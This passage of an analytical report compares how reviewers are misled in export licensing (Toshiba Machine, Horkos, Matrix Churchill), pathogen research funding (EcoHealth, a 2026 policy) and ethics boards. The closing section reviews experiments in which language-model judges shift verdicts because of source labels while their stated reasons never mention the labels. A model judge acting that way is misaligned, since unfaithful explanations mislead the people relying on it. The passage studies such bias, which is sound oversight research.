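The IRB test also cannot isolate the effect of technical language. The gel protocol combined scientific vocabulary with missing information, forged credentials and a false clearance, and GAO did not vary these one at a time. All three boards received the forged credentials, so those alone cannot explain why only Coast approved the protocol. Kutz's answers at the hearing suggest that only Coast received the false clearance, which could explain the difference. But the Coast doctor's email suggests that the board might have approved the gel without the clearance.

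The unpublished experiment with plain and technical versions of one protocol could separate these causes if the false clearance also went to some of the boards but not others. This would waste many volunteers' time, but developers could run a similar test on an automated monitor with much less effort by planting test cases.

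## Export licensing: misdescribed machines and official audits

GAO's undercover buyers never applied for an export licence, so the evidence on how well licensing officials read applications comes from companies that were later caught misdescribing their machines and from auditors who reviewed the government's files.

### Limits that depend on a specification

Whether a product needs a licence often depends on a number. For example, fermenters are tanks that can grow microbes for medicine or for weapons, and GAO reported in 2006 that BIS had lowered the limit for them from 100 litres to 20. An official can apply this rule without being a microbiologist, and anyone who doubts the exporter's figure can measure the tank.

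One important specification of a machine tool is how many axes it can control at once. An axis is a direction in which the machine moves the cutter or the workpiece, either along a line or around a pivot. A simple lathe needs two, because the cutter moves along the spinning workpiece and in towards its centre. Carving the twisted blade of a propeller usually takes five, because the machine has to tilt the cutter while moving it.

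The number of axes is harder to check than the size of a tank, because it depends partly on the electronic controller and its software. A different controller can turn a basic machine into an advanced one with the same steel frame. An official who has only the exporter's specification can see the number of axes but can't tell how easily the buyer could change it.

### Toshiba Machine

Toshiba Machine, a leading Japanese manufacturer, began selling machine tools to communist countries in 1975 to make up for falling demand after the oil shock. Japan restricted such sales under rules it shared with its Western allies through a body called COCOM. The company nevertheless sold the Soviet Union four propeller-milling machines for about ¥4.1 billion in total. Each worked like two five-axis machines sharing one axis, for a total of nine.

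Tokyo District Court's *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (1988) explains how the machines were exported. Toshiba Machine attached a two-axis controller to each machine, which made it a lathe that Japan did not restrict, and obtained a ministry certificate that export controls did not apply. The company had secretly designed another controller for conversion and installation in the Soviet Union, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg helped with the scheme.

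The company had altered the machine to fit the description, so an inspector who counted the axes at the dock would have found two. To discover the truth, the inspector would have needed to see the buyer's order or question why a two-axis lathe was selling for about a billion yen. The current American rule would be harder to evade this way, because it covers machines that can be equipped for numerical control, but it still relies on the manufacturer's specifications.

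The judges said the company had taken advantage of officials who assumed that applications were truthful "except in special cases" and who trusted a big trading company. That company's reputation worked as an authority cue. An employee of another trading firm reported the deception to COCOM; the ministry had not uncovered it. The people involved then agreed to destroy documents and give the ministry a false report.

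By then it was too late to prosecute anyone for exporting the machines. The convictions were for 12 cutter heads and some software that the company supplied in 1984, after Soviet engineers complained about the machines. The defendants called these ordinary parts and said they had not known they needed approval, but the judges did not believe them. The court fined the company ¥2 million, about a two-thousandth of what the machines were worth, and sentenced two managers to prison terms of 10 months and a year, with three years' probation. The company also lost business and faced administrative penalties.

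### Horkos

Between 2000 and 2008, Horkos, a machine-tool maker in Hiroshima, exported around 650 machines without licences, and its staff falsely labelled them as models with lower specifications, according to King's College London's *Export control violation by Japanese machine tool manufacturer* (2015). The machines appear to have had five axes. They went to 16 countries, including France and the United States, but the shipments to carmakers in South Korea and China drew the most attention.

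Employees reportedly told police, "It takes a long time to obtain the approval." They may have been trying to avoid delay more than refusal, and Japan might well have licensed many of the sales. King's does not identify any machine that ended up in a weapons programme. But because Horkos did not apply, officials could not judge whether a buyer might pass a machine on to such a programme.

A court convicted three Horkos employees and a former employee in 2009 and fined the company ¥47 million. The trade ministry then banned Horkos from exporting anything for five months. An exporter who labels a machine as uncontrolled may never apply for a licence, so better-trained licensing officers would not have helped much. Catching such cases requires someone to check goods that exporters say need no licence.

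### Matrix Churchill

Matrix Churchill was an English machine-tool maker that an Iraqi-controlled company bought in 1987. It supplied Iraq with machine tools for making shell fuses under one contract and rocket-launcher parts under another. Its licence applications stated a civilian use, and the British government approved them. HM Customs & Excise, which brought the prosecution, gives its own account of what followed in *The Prosecution of Henderson, Abraham and Allen (Matrix Churchill)* (1996).

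A lathe can make car parts or shell fuses, so an application could describe the machine accurately and still mislead officials about its intended use. The prosecution argued that the machines, their tooling and their computer programs formed a package specially designed for military purposes. In a Commons debate after the trial, recorded in Hansard, the opposition MP Robin Cook said the machines came programmed to make fuses and shell cases. Richard Page, a Conservative MP, replied that he knew of no machine tool that couldn't be converted to military use. If both were right, officials would have learned more from the programs than from the description of the lathe.

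In January 1988 Alan Clark, then a trade minister, met the Machine Tools Trade Association to discuss these exports. An official at the meeting later said that any guidance had concerned machines supplied in good faith for civilian production, and Clark signed a similar statement. Customs charged three of the company's directors in 1991.

Clark gave evidence at their trial in November 1992. Under cross-examination he in effect accepted that the manufacturers might well have concluded from the meeting that they need not state the true use, and that they might have thought a "clerk" would reject any application that mentioned military use. The prosecutor decided that this contradicted Clark's earlier statement and dropped the case, and the judge directed the jury to acquit.

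Parts of the government had also received intelligence about the company. Paul Henderson, one of the defendants, had been an informant who gave an intelligence agency a bundle of blueprints in 1989 and information about the rocket project in 1990, but nobody connected the two. Customs maintains that he never revealed that the contracts in the case were for military production. Customs investigators saw a relevant intelligence report in 1989 but missed its significance, and the report was routinely destroyed the following May.

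After the trial collapsed, the prime minister asked a senior judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate. Scott's inquiry took evidence from 268 witnesses, and he published his report in February 1996 (Hansard, 1996). Hain (1996), a Labour MP, cited the report in a parliamentary motion. According to the motion, a defence ministry official wrote in December 1988 that intelligence sources expected the lathes to be used to make shells and munitions, and defence ministers had received this information.

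William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister who had agreed to the licences, apparently did not know. Scott concluded that Waldegrave "would not have given way" if he had known the true state of the intelligence, and that ministers were not to blame for his ignorance. These findings appear in HM Treasury's *Scott Clears Waldegrave of Intent to Mislead* (1996), a selection of extracts that Waldegrave's own department published at the time.

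Even that selection includes some criticism. Ministers had relaxed their guidelines on exports to Iraq but called the change an interpretation of the old policy. Scott did not accept this description, and thought Waldegrave's letters on the subject were "apt to mislead", though not deliberately. HM Customs & Excise's *Statement by the Chairman of Customs and Excise* (1996) reports that Scott found no impropriety in the prosecution but did find "certain shortcomings".

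The Japanese ministry did not have the facts about Toshiba's machines, but it might have obtained them by asking more searching questions. In Britain, even close study of the application would not have shown an official what the defence ministry already had on file. The meeting with Clark also suggests that asking manufacturers for more detail would not have helped much if they believed the government preferred not to be told.

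### Approved licences for China

American auditors have examined several parts of the export control system and were most favourable about licensing. For *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General reviewed a statistical sample of 76 of the 17,801 applications for exports to China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022. The auditors read the documents, interviewed the licensing officers and found no approval that broke the rules.

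The officers confirm that each item's description matches its classification and that industry generally uses such items for the stated purpose. They also check the names of the parties, consult other departments and have a senior officer review the decision.

The auditors gave their result a margin of error of zero, which is too generous. If this had been a simple random sample, a true failure rate of up to about 4 percent would be compatible with 76 clean files, and 4 percent of 17,801 is roughly 700 licences. (The real sample included extra applications for Hong Kong, so this is only approximate.)

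A more serious limitation is that the auditors checked the applications against the control list and other records but did not examine the goods. "Two-axis lathe" would have matched the classification that Toshiba Machine wanted, and Matrix Churchill's stated purpose, making civilian parts, would also have seemed normal for a lathe. The audit is good evidence that officers follow the procedures, but it cannot establish that applicants told them the truth. It also excluded exports made without a licence, such as Horkos's, and applications that BIS refused, so it provides no evidence about false refusals.

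### Review by other departments

The State Department controls goods designed for the military, usually more strictly than BIS controls dual-use goods. A company can therefore gain if BIS classifies a military item as dual-use, whether or not the company meant to mislead anyone. In the 1990s BIS's parent department classified some missile technology as dual-use, and it was improperly exported to China. The National Security Council responded in 1996 with guidance on when to refer classification requests to State and Defense.

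GAO found in 2002 that BIS had referred 40 of the 12,457 requests it completed over four years. The departments agreed that 9 of the 40 belonged with BIS and 12 with State. Another 18 needed further review, and the company withdrew the last one. The referred cases were probably unusually doubtful, so the error rate among the other 12,417 was likely much lower.

GAO identified 253 further requests that seemed to meet BIS's own criteria for referral. The problem was less serious than that total suggests, because in 212 of these cases BIS had not classified the item. It had told the company to go to the State Department, but had not notified the department. Several of the companies then failed to register with State as the law required.

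GAO found several wrong classifications. One company received a classification that let it sell explosives detectors to most countries without a licence. A competitor that had been applying to the State Department for licences to sell the same devices complained, which exposed the mistake. About two-thirds of BIS's classifications covered items that generally needed no licence for most destinations, so other departments might never have had another chance to see them.

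BIS required companies to submit precise technical specifications, but not to say whether the military had been the original customer. An engineer can learn from a night-vision device's specifications how well it works, but may not learn that it began as a weapon sight. BIS said its staff were experienced enough to classify items without this information, and it disputed GAO's findings. It also worried that referrals would cause delays, although it was already taking a median of 39 days to answer requests due in 14.

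Agencies that review the same item separately can disagree. When the State Department asked Defense and Commerce, BIS's parent department, which items State should control, their recommendations conflicted 35 percent of the time. Resolving a conflict added a median of 51 days. Two companies told GAO that delays had made them reluctant to ask for a decision again, and a company that doesn't ask may classify the goods itself. Slow reviews can therefore lead companies to submit fewer doubtful cases, much as Horkos's employees avoided the Japanese ministry.

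GAO recommended that the departments agree on criteria for referral, but they had not done so by 2006. In fiscal year 2005, BIS referred 10 of 5,370 requests.

Other departments see most licence applications, but they don't always see what BIS knows about the buyer. BIS writes reports on how risky particular foreign companies are and keeps them on a classified website. Defense and Energy officials told GAO in 2025 that few of their staff had access to it. Energy officials added that they sometimes didn't know a report existed. In the Matrix Churchill case, too, the people deciding on the licences did not see what others in government had in their files.

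Defense officials also named seven licences from which BIS had removed agreed conditions without consulting the Defense Department. BIS said it had done this in only five cases, and that it removed those conditions because they repeated the exporter's assurances or did not apply to the sale. Defense staff discovered the changes by chance while looking up precedents for new applications.

BIS's parent department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including one to give reviewers access to all the relevant information. In December 2025, however, it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still considers the recommendations valid and lists all four as open.

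### Watchlists

BIS also compares the names on licence applications with an internal watchlist of people and organisations that may need closer scrutiny. The comparison doesn't require any understanding of the technology, so jargon in the product description cannot affect it. But it works only if the right names are on the list and the computer checks every name on the application.

In 2006 the list had about 50,000 names. GAO compared it with public government documents and found 147 parties missing, including 28 organisations that the State Department had reported as committing acts of terror and five parties that BIS itself had banned from exporting. At least two of the 147 were missing because employees thought a colleague had added them.

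The computer also missed some names because it checked only five fields of the application form. BIS told applicants with more parties to list the rest under "Additional Information", which the computer did not check. GAO found that this affected at least 1,187 applications over eight years. BIS knew about the problem but had not tried to count the affected applications.

BIS's parent department replied that nobody on GAO's list of 147 had received a licence, which suggests that the gaps had done little harm so far. It also said that several agencies reviewed most applications, but this point is weaker because Defense and State kept no such lists for these applications and assumed that BIS had already checked everyone. Even a complete list would not have included the front company that GAO invented for its undercover purchases, since a new company has no record.

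### Checks after export

A visit to the buyer's factory can reveal information missing from both the application and the watchlist. If Japanese officials had been able to inspect the Soviet plant, they might have found nine axes in operation. BIS makes some of these visits, called post-shipment verifications. It has also inspected some goods that supposedly needed no licence, which lets it see whether exporters are classifying their products correctly.

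In a 2004 report, GAO looked at 7,680 licences that BIS had granted over three years for sales to countries such as China, India and Russia. Nearly all had conditions, such as a ban on military use. BIS had checked about 6 percent of the licences after shipment. It rated 82 percent of those checks favourable, but in 62 of the favourable ones, more than a sixth, no agent had seen the item. When agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal cameras, all but one of the cameras were out in the field, and the agents took the company's word for how people were using them.

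The agents were mainly criminal investigators. Of the 26 who answered GAO's survey, more than three-quarters had received no training in electronics, telecommunications and several other technologies that together accounted for 89 percent of the checks. About two-thirds said it was easy to assess whether buyers of machine tools were complying with their licences, but most did not find it easy for software or dangerous microbes. But an agent who finds a lathe easy to inspect may still not know how to tell whether someone has changed the controller.

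BIS did better when it prepared for a particular visit. Before one check on chipmaking machines in China, a team of government engineers spent a day learning about the equipment and how to tell whether the buyer was obeying the licence. They then inspected the machines and concluded that the buyer was complying.

Some buyers did not understand the rules either. Only 5 of the 25 companies GAO visited had a copy of their licence conditions. Indian companies often thought "conditions" meant the terms of sale, and one produced its sales contract when GAO asked to see its licence conditions. BIS later required exporters to give buyers the conditions in writing.

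BIS still checks only a tiny share of exports. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counted 642 post-shipment verifications for 9.3 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, or about one in 14,600. This rate isn't comparable with the earlier 6 percent, because the export total includes ordinary goods that need no licence. Because there are so few checks, their value depends heavily on whether BIS chooses the right shipments and acts on the results.

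The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had trouble screening shipments consistently and documenting its analysis. For the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), auditors asked the specialists who look for goods that might reach Russia or Belarus how they chose shipments to check. Most did not say they used BIS's own guidelines, and one was not familiar with them. One specialist searched shipments up to a year old, and another went back five years. The specialists worked through millions of records largely by hand and kept no record of their analysis, so the auditors couldn't tell whether they had picked the riskiest shipments.

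Of the 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong, 99 were still open long after BIS should have closed them, and 23 of these had never taken place. For 13 checks with unsatisfactory results, staff had not added the Chinese parties to the watchlist. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, and BIS then added the missing parties, opened investigations or did both. It agreed to monitor the checks more closely, but its case-management system cannot send reminders about overdue checks, and BIS has no plans to add this feature because it intends to overhaul the system.

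## Pathogen research: rules based on labels and rules based on outcomes

Officials who fund research on viruses and bacteria have a harder task than export officials, who can measure a fermenter or count the axes of a lathe. The danger in this research may lie in a microbe that doesn't exist until someone does the experiment. Americans have argued about such "gain of function" experiments for more than a decade. The term is a poor guide to which experiments are dangerous, and a US policy of July 2026 defines the dangerous kind by what the research could produce.

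### What "gain of function" covers

Geneticists use "gain of function" for any new ability that an organism acquires through a genetic change, in nature or in a laboratory. A mutation that makes human cells multiply into a tumour can be a gain of function, and researchers don't need a biosafety committee's approval to study such a mutation.

Godbold, Sharkey and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning dangerous gain of function*, searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found 20,099 papers with "gain of function" in the title or abstract. About 73 percent did not mention a microbe and were mostly about human genes. The researchers sorted the rest with software and by hand, using the federal government's seven criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research. They first picked out 145 papers, but 59 of these were reviews or commentaries, and 47 were about drug resistance, mostly in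 naturally occurring microbes. Only 15 papers, or about one in 1,340 of the original results, described experiments that met the criteria.

The exact number depends on judgement, because drug resistance is one of the seven criteria and a stricter reader might have kept some of the 47. But even if all 145 had qualified, they would have made up less than 1 percent of the papers that use the term.

A search for "gain of function" would also miss most of the experiments that matter. Godbold and colleagues found 62 papers in which scientists moved genetic material from one microbe to another and showed that the recipient gained an ability that helps microbes cause disease. Most of these experiments met the federal criteria, and the exceptions gave the microbe only the ability to stick to cells. Only 12 of the papers used the phrase in the title or abstract. The 62 came from a collection that the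 researchers had built for other projects, so the proportion might differ in a random sample. Still, an office that screened proposals for the phrase would stop thousands of harmless studies and let most of this group through. An applicant could avoid the screen without lying, since many scientists in the field don't use the phrase.

Sorting experiments by technique would not work much better. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that scientists use the same procedures for gain-of-function research as for loss-of-function research, which weakens a pathogen.

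Scientists have complained about the term "gain-of-function" for years. In Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* (2024), the immunologist Gigi Gronvall calls it "a terrible, terrible term" that someone created "just to pick something". The term became widely known through two experiments that made bird flu more transmissible. Some experts prefer narrower names for the riskiest work, such as "gain-of-function research of concern", but GAO (2026) notes that people still disagree about the terms and their definitions.

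### NIH questions a coronavirus grant

In October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for some gain-of-function research. The pause covered projects based on their expected outcome rather than that label. It applied to those that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the respiratory route, in mammals, so someone had to predict what each experiment would produce.

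EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, was then studying the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of NIH, funded the work through a grant, and the Wuhan Institute of Virology was one of EcoHealth's partners. In a May 2016 progress report, EcoHealth described plans for experiments with hybrid coronaviruses.

NIAID's staff noticed the plans, and in a letter of May 28, NIAID (2016) told EcoHealth that part of the project appeared to fall under the pause and that it would withhold the next year's money until the question was settled. It gave EcoHealth 15 days to send its own "determination" of whether the pause applied, with a detailed explanation and a prediction for each hybrid virus. If the pause applied, EcoHealth could change the experiments or drop them. The officials would start from the applicant's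 own answer, as with a classification request at BIS.

EcoHealth replied on June 8 that the work was highly unlikely to have any potential to cause disease, according to HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025). The Intercept's *NIH Officials Worked With EcoHealth Alliance to Evade Restrictions on Coronavirus Experiments* (2021) gives more of the argument, based on notes that congressional staff took when NIH let them read the correspondence. Peter Daszak, EcoHealth's president, wrote that the hybrids were very different from the SARS virus that had infected people. He added that nobody had shown the parent of the SARS-like hybrids could infect humans, and that earlier research suggested the hybrids would be no more harmful to animals.

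Daszak also proposed a safeguard. If a hybrid grew much faster than certain benchmarks, or grew more efficiently in human airway cells, EcoHealth would stop the experiments with it, inform NIAID and help decide what to do next.

NIAID accepted the argument on July 7 and made part of the safeguard a condition of the grant. If any hybrid grew more than ten times as much as its parent strain, EcoHealth had to stop all experiments with those viruses and send the data to NIAID and to the Wuhan institute's biosafety committee. The condition did not mention human airway cells.

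Critics objected to the argument and to NIAID adopting the grantee's own rule. The virologist Jesse Bloom told The Intercept that EcoHealth later justified renewing the grant by saying that viruses like these could cause a pandemic. He asked how it could also argue that they should be exempt from the rules for such viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist, compared NIH to a teacher who lets students set and grade their own homework.

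Bloom's objection is strong, but the two claims don't strictly contradict each other. The question under the pause was whether an experiment would make a virus more dangerous, and a virus can be dangerous in nature without becoming more so in the laboratory. Specialists can also reasonably suggest which warning sign to watch for, since they may know best. NIH said it had added the condition "out of an abundance of caution". The problem is that EcoHealth supplied both the prediction that released its money and the test of whether that prediction had failed.

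### How NIH monitored the condition

A stopping condition lets a funder act on what an experiment produces, so less depends on the original forecast. But someone has to measure the result and report it. In this case, the Wuhan institute ran the experiments, EcoHealth was responsible for supervising the institute, and NIH relied on EcoHealth's reports.

The condition changed over time. HHS acknowledges that NIH left it out of the 2017 award notice by mistake. The 2018 notice required EcoHealth to notify NIAID "immediately" of excessive growth, but no longer required it to stop the experiments first. The notice also compared growth with that of "wild type strains" instead of the parent strain. By then, a new federal framework had replaced the pause. In July 2018, a few weeks after the notice, NIAID told EcoHealth that the experiments did not need review under that framework either.

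EcoHealth's progress report for the year ending in May 2019 was due that September, but NIH did not receive it until August 2021. HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) found no evidence that NIH had told EcoHealth before July 2021 that the report was late, although departmental policy required NIH to follow up within 30 days of the deadline. When NIH staff read the report, they concluded that a virus had exceeded the growth limit and that EcoHealth should have told them immediately.

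EcoHealth disagreed, saying that it had described the same experiment in its April 2018 progress report and that nobody at NIH had raised any concern at the time. Daszak also argued that the figures did not measure growth in the sense the condition intended, and that the difference between the viruses had disappeared by the end of the experiment. Virologists who spoke to The Intercept rejected this, and one called it "hairsplitting". But the condition did not specify how or when in an experiment to measure growth, which left room for the dispute. The export rules for machine tools, by contrast, specify how the manufacturer should determine the number.

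The HHS Office of Inspector General agreed with NIH that an annual progress report is not an immediate notification, but found that NIH had never clearly defined how, or how soon, EcoHealth should notify it. The auditors did not judge whether the virus had exceeded the limit or whether NIAID had been right to exempt the work in 2016, which they considered scientific questions outside their expertise. They noted that under NIAID's later procedures, staff were to "err on the side of inclusion" when deciding whether to refer research for further review.

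NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks to find out whether the two progress reports described one experiment or two. EcoHealth did not have them, so it forwarded the request to the Wuhan institute and received nothing. NIH then found that EcoHealth's agreement with the institute lacked the required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to records. Reviewers had stopped GAO's impostors by requesting underlying evidence, because they could refuse approval until they got it. NIH, however, asked more than two years after the grant year had ended, when it could punish a refusal but could no longer stop the experiments.

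EcoHealth blamed the late report on being locked out of NIH's online system. NIH examined the system's logs and found no lockout. In January 2025, HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years, citing the late report, the failure to give immediate notice and the missing notebooks, among other things. EcoHealth had just dismissed Daszak and offered to accept an independent monitor and stop supporting research on genetically recombined viruses. The HHS official who made the decision thought these changes had come too late to be believable.

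NIAID's specialists understood the progress report well enough to spot the experiments and ask good questions, so technical language does not seem to have been the main problem. But they depended on the grantee to predict the outcome and report the results, and when the results did not arrive, nobody asked for them for almost two years.

### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the old name but gives "dangerous gain-of-function research" a definition that doesn't depend on what scientists call their work. To fall under it, research with a biological agent, such as a virus, bacterium or toxin, must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

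1. making the agent more harmful;
2. disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or helping it evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

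The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. Research that meets both parts of the definition cannot receive federal money.

These outcomes are almost the same as those in a 2012 federal policy. That policy applied them to only 15 pathogens and toxins, so an official could begin by checking a list of names. The new policy applies them to any biological agent. This closes a gap, because a scientist could make an unlisted microbe more dangerous than a listed one. It also requires many more people to interpret the criteria, including scientists who have never worked with a listed pathogen.

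The investigator, the scientist who leads the project, must first decide whether the research is dangerous or potentially dangerous under the policy, and attest to that decision in writing before applying for funding. A negative attestation is a statement that the research is neither. Potentially dangerous research is work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious consequences. The government may fund it after a review confirms that it does not fall into the prohibited category.

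A designated official at the investigator's institution then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful, and the institution attests that someone has evaluated the proposal and that the investigator's attestation is correct. If the research might qualify as dangerous, the investigator must also prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits with an institutional committee of at least five members who know the relevant science.

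Officials at the funding agency read the attestations for proposals they are considering and look for dangerous work that the applicants failed to identify. Potentially dangerous proposals go to a single independent review body that serves the whole government. Its members must include experts in microbiology, biosafety, medicine, ethics and law enforcement, among other fields, and must have no conflicts of interest. Intelligence agencies and other departments can share what they know, which might prevent the kind of failure that occurred in the Matrix Churchill case. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days, but the funding agency makes the decision.

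After an award, the institutional committee checks at least once a year that the investigator is following the approved safety plan. If the work may have become dangerous, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funder within 24 hours. No such deadline applied in the dispute between EcoHealth and NIH.

An investigator or institution that breaks the rules may lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. These penalties can apply to a deliberately false negative attestation and to a failure to recognise and report unexpected dangerous results. The policy also makes compliance relevant to the government's decision to pay, which could expose violators to lawsuits under the False Claims Act. Investigators may report harmless work as potentially dangerous to avoid the penalties, or sign a negative attestation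 in a doubtful case to avoid months of delay.

The independent body "may randomly review and audit up to 25%" of the negative attestations each year, but the policy sets no minimum, so the body could audit none. The policy also doesn't specify whether auditors would read only the proposal or look at laboratory records too. Reading the proposal alone could reveal that an investigator had misapplied the criteria, but it would be much less likely to reveal that the investigator had misdescribed the experiment. Similarly, the audit of BIS's files could not establish whether the exporters had told the truth.

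### The investigator's part in the risk assessment

When a proposal goes to the independent body, the investigator and the institutional committee jointly write the full assessment of its risks and benefits and the plan for reducing the risks. They also answer any further questions. The independent experts therefore begin with an account that the applicant helped to write, much as NIAID did in 2016.

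Some of this is unavoidable, because the investigator usually knows most about the experiment. Members of the institutional committee must have no conflicts of interest in the research they review, which offers some protection, but the institution that sets up the committee will also receive the grant. The committee need not include members of the local community, so if an assessment mentions a hazard only in a technical phrase, there may be no outsider to ask what it means.

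The independent body can consider "other relevant information", and its members should know enough to question the assessment. But it will not routinely review proposals with negative attestations. Unless the funding agency notices a mistake, those proposals depend on the investigator's classification and the institution's confirmation. Federal guidance advises against letting investigators exempt their own studies of people from review, but the 2026 policy lets investigators classify their own proposals first and has other people check the classification.

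### Objections to the breadth of the definition

Even experts disagree about which experiments have the seven outcomes. Godbold and colleagues asked three professionals, each with at least 15 years' experience in biodefence or virology, to judge 22 papers in which scientists had modified viruses. All three agreed that nine papers met the criteria and that six did not, but they split on the other seven. (The published table lists one paper twice, once as unanimous and once as split, so these counts are slightly uncertain.)

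The three evaluators might have disagreed more often if they had worked independently, but the most experienced one assessed each paper first and the other two then said whether they agreed. They were also judging finished experiments, whereas a funder has to judge a proposal. In one of the papers they disagreed on, the experiment had not made the virus better at suppressing its host's defences, although the first evaluator thought the scientists had expected it to. Under the new policy, that expectation could matter as much as the result, because research can qualify based on an outcome the scientists seek but never achieve.

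Suppose a microbiologist wants to learn how a common hospital bacterium becomes resistant to an antibiotic. If the study would produce resistant bacteria, it might have the third outcome on the list. It would then count as dangerous if it could have serious consequences for society, and two sensible people could disagree about that. One might sign a negative attestation, while the other might send a proposal for months of review or decide not to write one.

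Godbold and colleagues think uncertainty about the criteria has probably made scientists hesitant to propose important research. They cite reports that both NIH-funded researchers and NIH's own policy office had trouble applying the criteria consistently. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024), earlier policies had already delayed or discouraged lower-risk studies of influenza and coronaviruses. Nobody has counted the useful projects that scientists abandoned for this reason, and counting them would be difficult because there is no record of proposals that were never written.

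The U.S. Government responds that the definition is narrower than the list of outcomes suggests, and that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or defences against biological weapons. Research has "the potential" for an outcome only if relevant experts expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", so results that are technically possible but highly unlikely don't count. The requirement of serious consequences should also exclude much ordinary laboratory work. Agencies can request a review within 30 days in a declared emergency or when research is critical to national security.

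These limits help, but they leave much to interpretation. The policy sets no number for "non-trivial", and serious consequences can include trade losses as well as disease. A footnote says that reviewers should weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medical treatments, yet the prohibition has no exception for beneficial work. The policy also permits potentially dangerous research after review, but it describes the required safety plan as "not a plan on how to allow for" such research, so investigators could reasonably be unsure what the plan should contain.

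Godbold and colleagues recommend giving reviewers worked examples and a list of genetic sequences with known harmful functions. The list would bring back part of the old list-based approach, as an aid to judgement. This seems sensible, though these researchers have been compiling such a list since 2005 and are likely to think it useful. Worked examples of borderline proposals, with reasons for each decision, would help investigators as well as reviewers.

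### Implementation

The policy is dated July 20, 2026, and the White House released it on July 28. Agencies had until late October (90 days) to establish the independent body and until late November (120 days) to publish guidance. Research institutions have until late January 2027 (180 days) to set up their committees and appoint the responsible officials.

In the meantime, a suspension that began in 2025 remains in force. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), all projects already identified as potentially dangerous will remain paused until the agency has its own requirements in place. They were still suspended on August 12, when Cobb (2026) summarised the policy for a federation of scientific societies in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. Some of these projects may be acceptable under the new definition, so the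 pause could be causing temporary false refusals.

The independent body must publish an annual report on its recommendations. If the report gives reasons as well as totals, scientists can see how the body interprets "substantial risk" and "non-trivial likelihood". Counting the dangerous projects that proceeded on a negative attestation would require audits, which the policy leaves optional.

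## Experiments on language models as judges

Testing two versions of the same proposal is much easier with a language model than with an ethics committee. Researchers show the model two versions of a text that differ in one detail and check whether its verdict changes. Most of these experiments use model judges, which are language models that score, rank or approve text or actions.

Developers usually decide whether to rely on a model judge by checking how well it agrees with human raters. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) object in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that the human ratings are often inconsistent themselves, because researchers give raters vague instructions and define the same criterion in different ways. An experiment can avoid this problem by changing one detail and comparing the judge's own verdicts, which requires no human ratings. If the judge switches its preference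 from one answer to the other when only a label has changed, one of its verdicts must be wrong, unless the answers are equally good.

### Labels on identical answers

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They added a made-up statement about each text, for example that a human expert had written it or that its source was unknown. Then they swapped the statements and asked again.

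They summarised the results as a verdict shift rate (VSR). Let $P(A,B)$ be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first text when that text has label $A$ and the second has label $B$. Then

$$\text{VSR} = P(A,B) - P(B,A).$$

A judge that ignored the labels would score zero. Since the texts stay in the same order, a habit of favouring whichever comes first cannot produce a shift by itself. These are GPT-4o's results for the factual questions, published in September 2025:

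| Labels compared | First answer chosen | After swapping the labels | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and unknown | 62% | 44% | 18 points |
| Human and unknown | 54% | 47% | 7 points |
| Human and language model | 45% | 41% | 4 points |
| Language model and unknown | 43% | 39% | 4 points |
| Written in 2025 and in 1950 | 72% | 42% | 30 points |

The researchers define the VSR as the proportion of verdicts that flip, but their calculation gives only the net change. An 18-point result could mean that 25 verdicts moved towards the expert and 7 moved away. A 4-point shift is a net change of only four pairs, so the lower part of this ranking is uncertain. The "expert" result comes from one model and one set of 100 pairs, and the researchers never compared "expert" directly with "human".

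In February 2026, most of the same researchers extended the work to six models in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026). The paper used the same two sources of texts and repeated the GPT-4o figures for the "expert" label, so it is not an independent confirmation. The effects of labels varied widely between models. When one story was labelled "human" and the other "language model", verdicts shifted towards the "human" story by 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 45 for Gemma 3 27B, the smallest and largest shifts. Labelling the stories' authors "educated" or "uneducated" shifted Qwen3-235B's verdicts by 74 points. Labels for the author's gender had no consistent effect on any of the six models.

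The judges also had to give a short reason for each choice. In the 2025 experiments, none of the reasons mentioned a label, and they referred instead to qualities of the text, such as clarity or completeness. In 2026, the six models mentioned the source labels in at most 2 percent of their reasons. The instructions may partly explain this, because the judges were asked why the chosen response was better and told to consider correctness and clarity. Still, a person who read only the reasons would not learn that the labels affected the choices.

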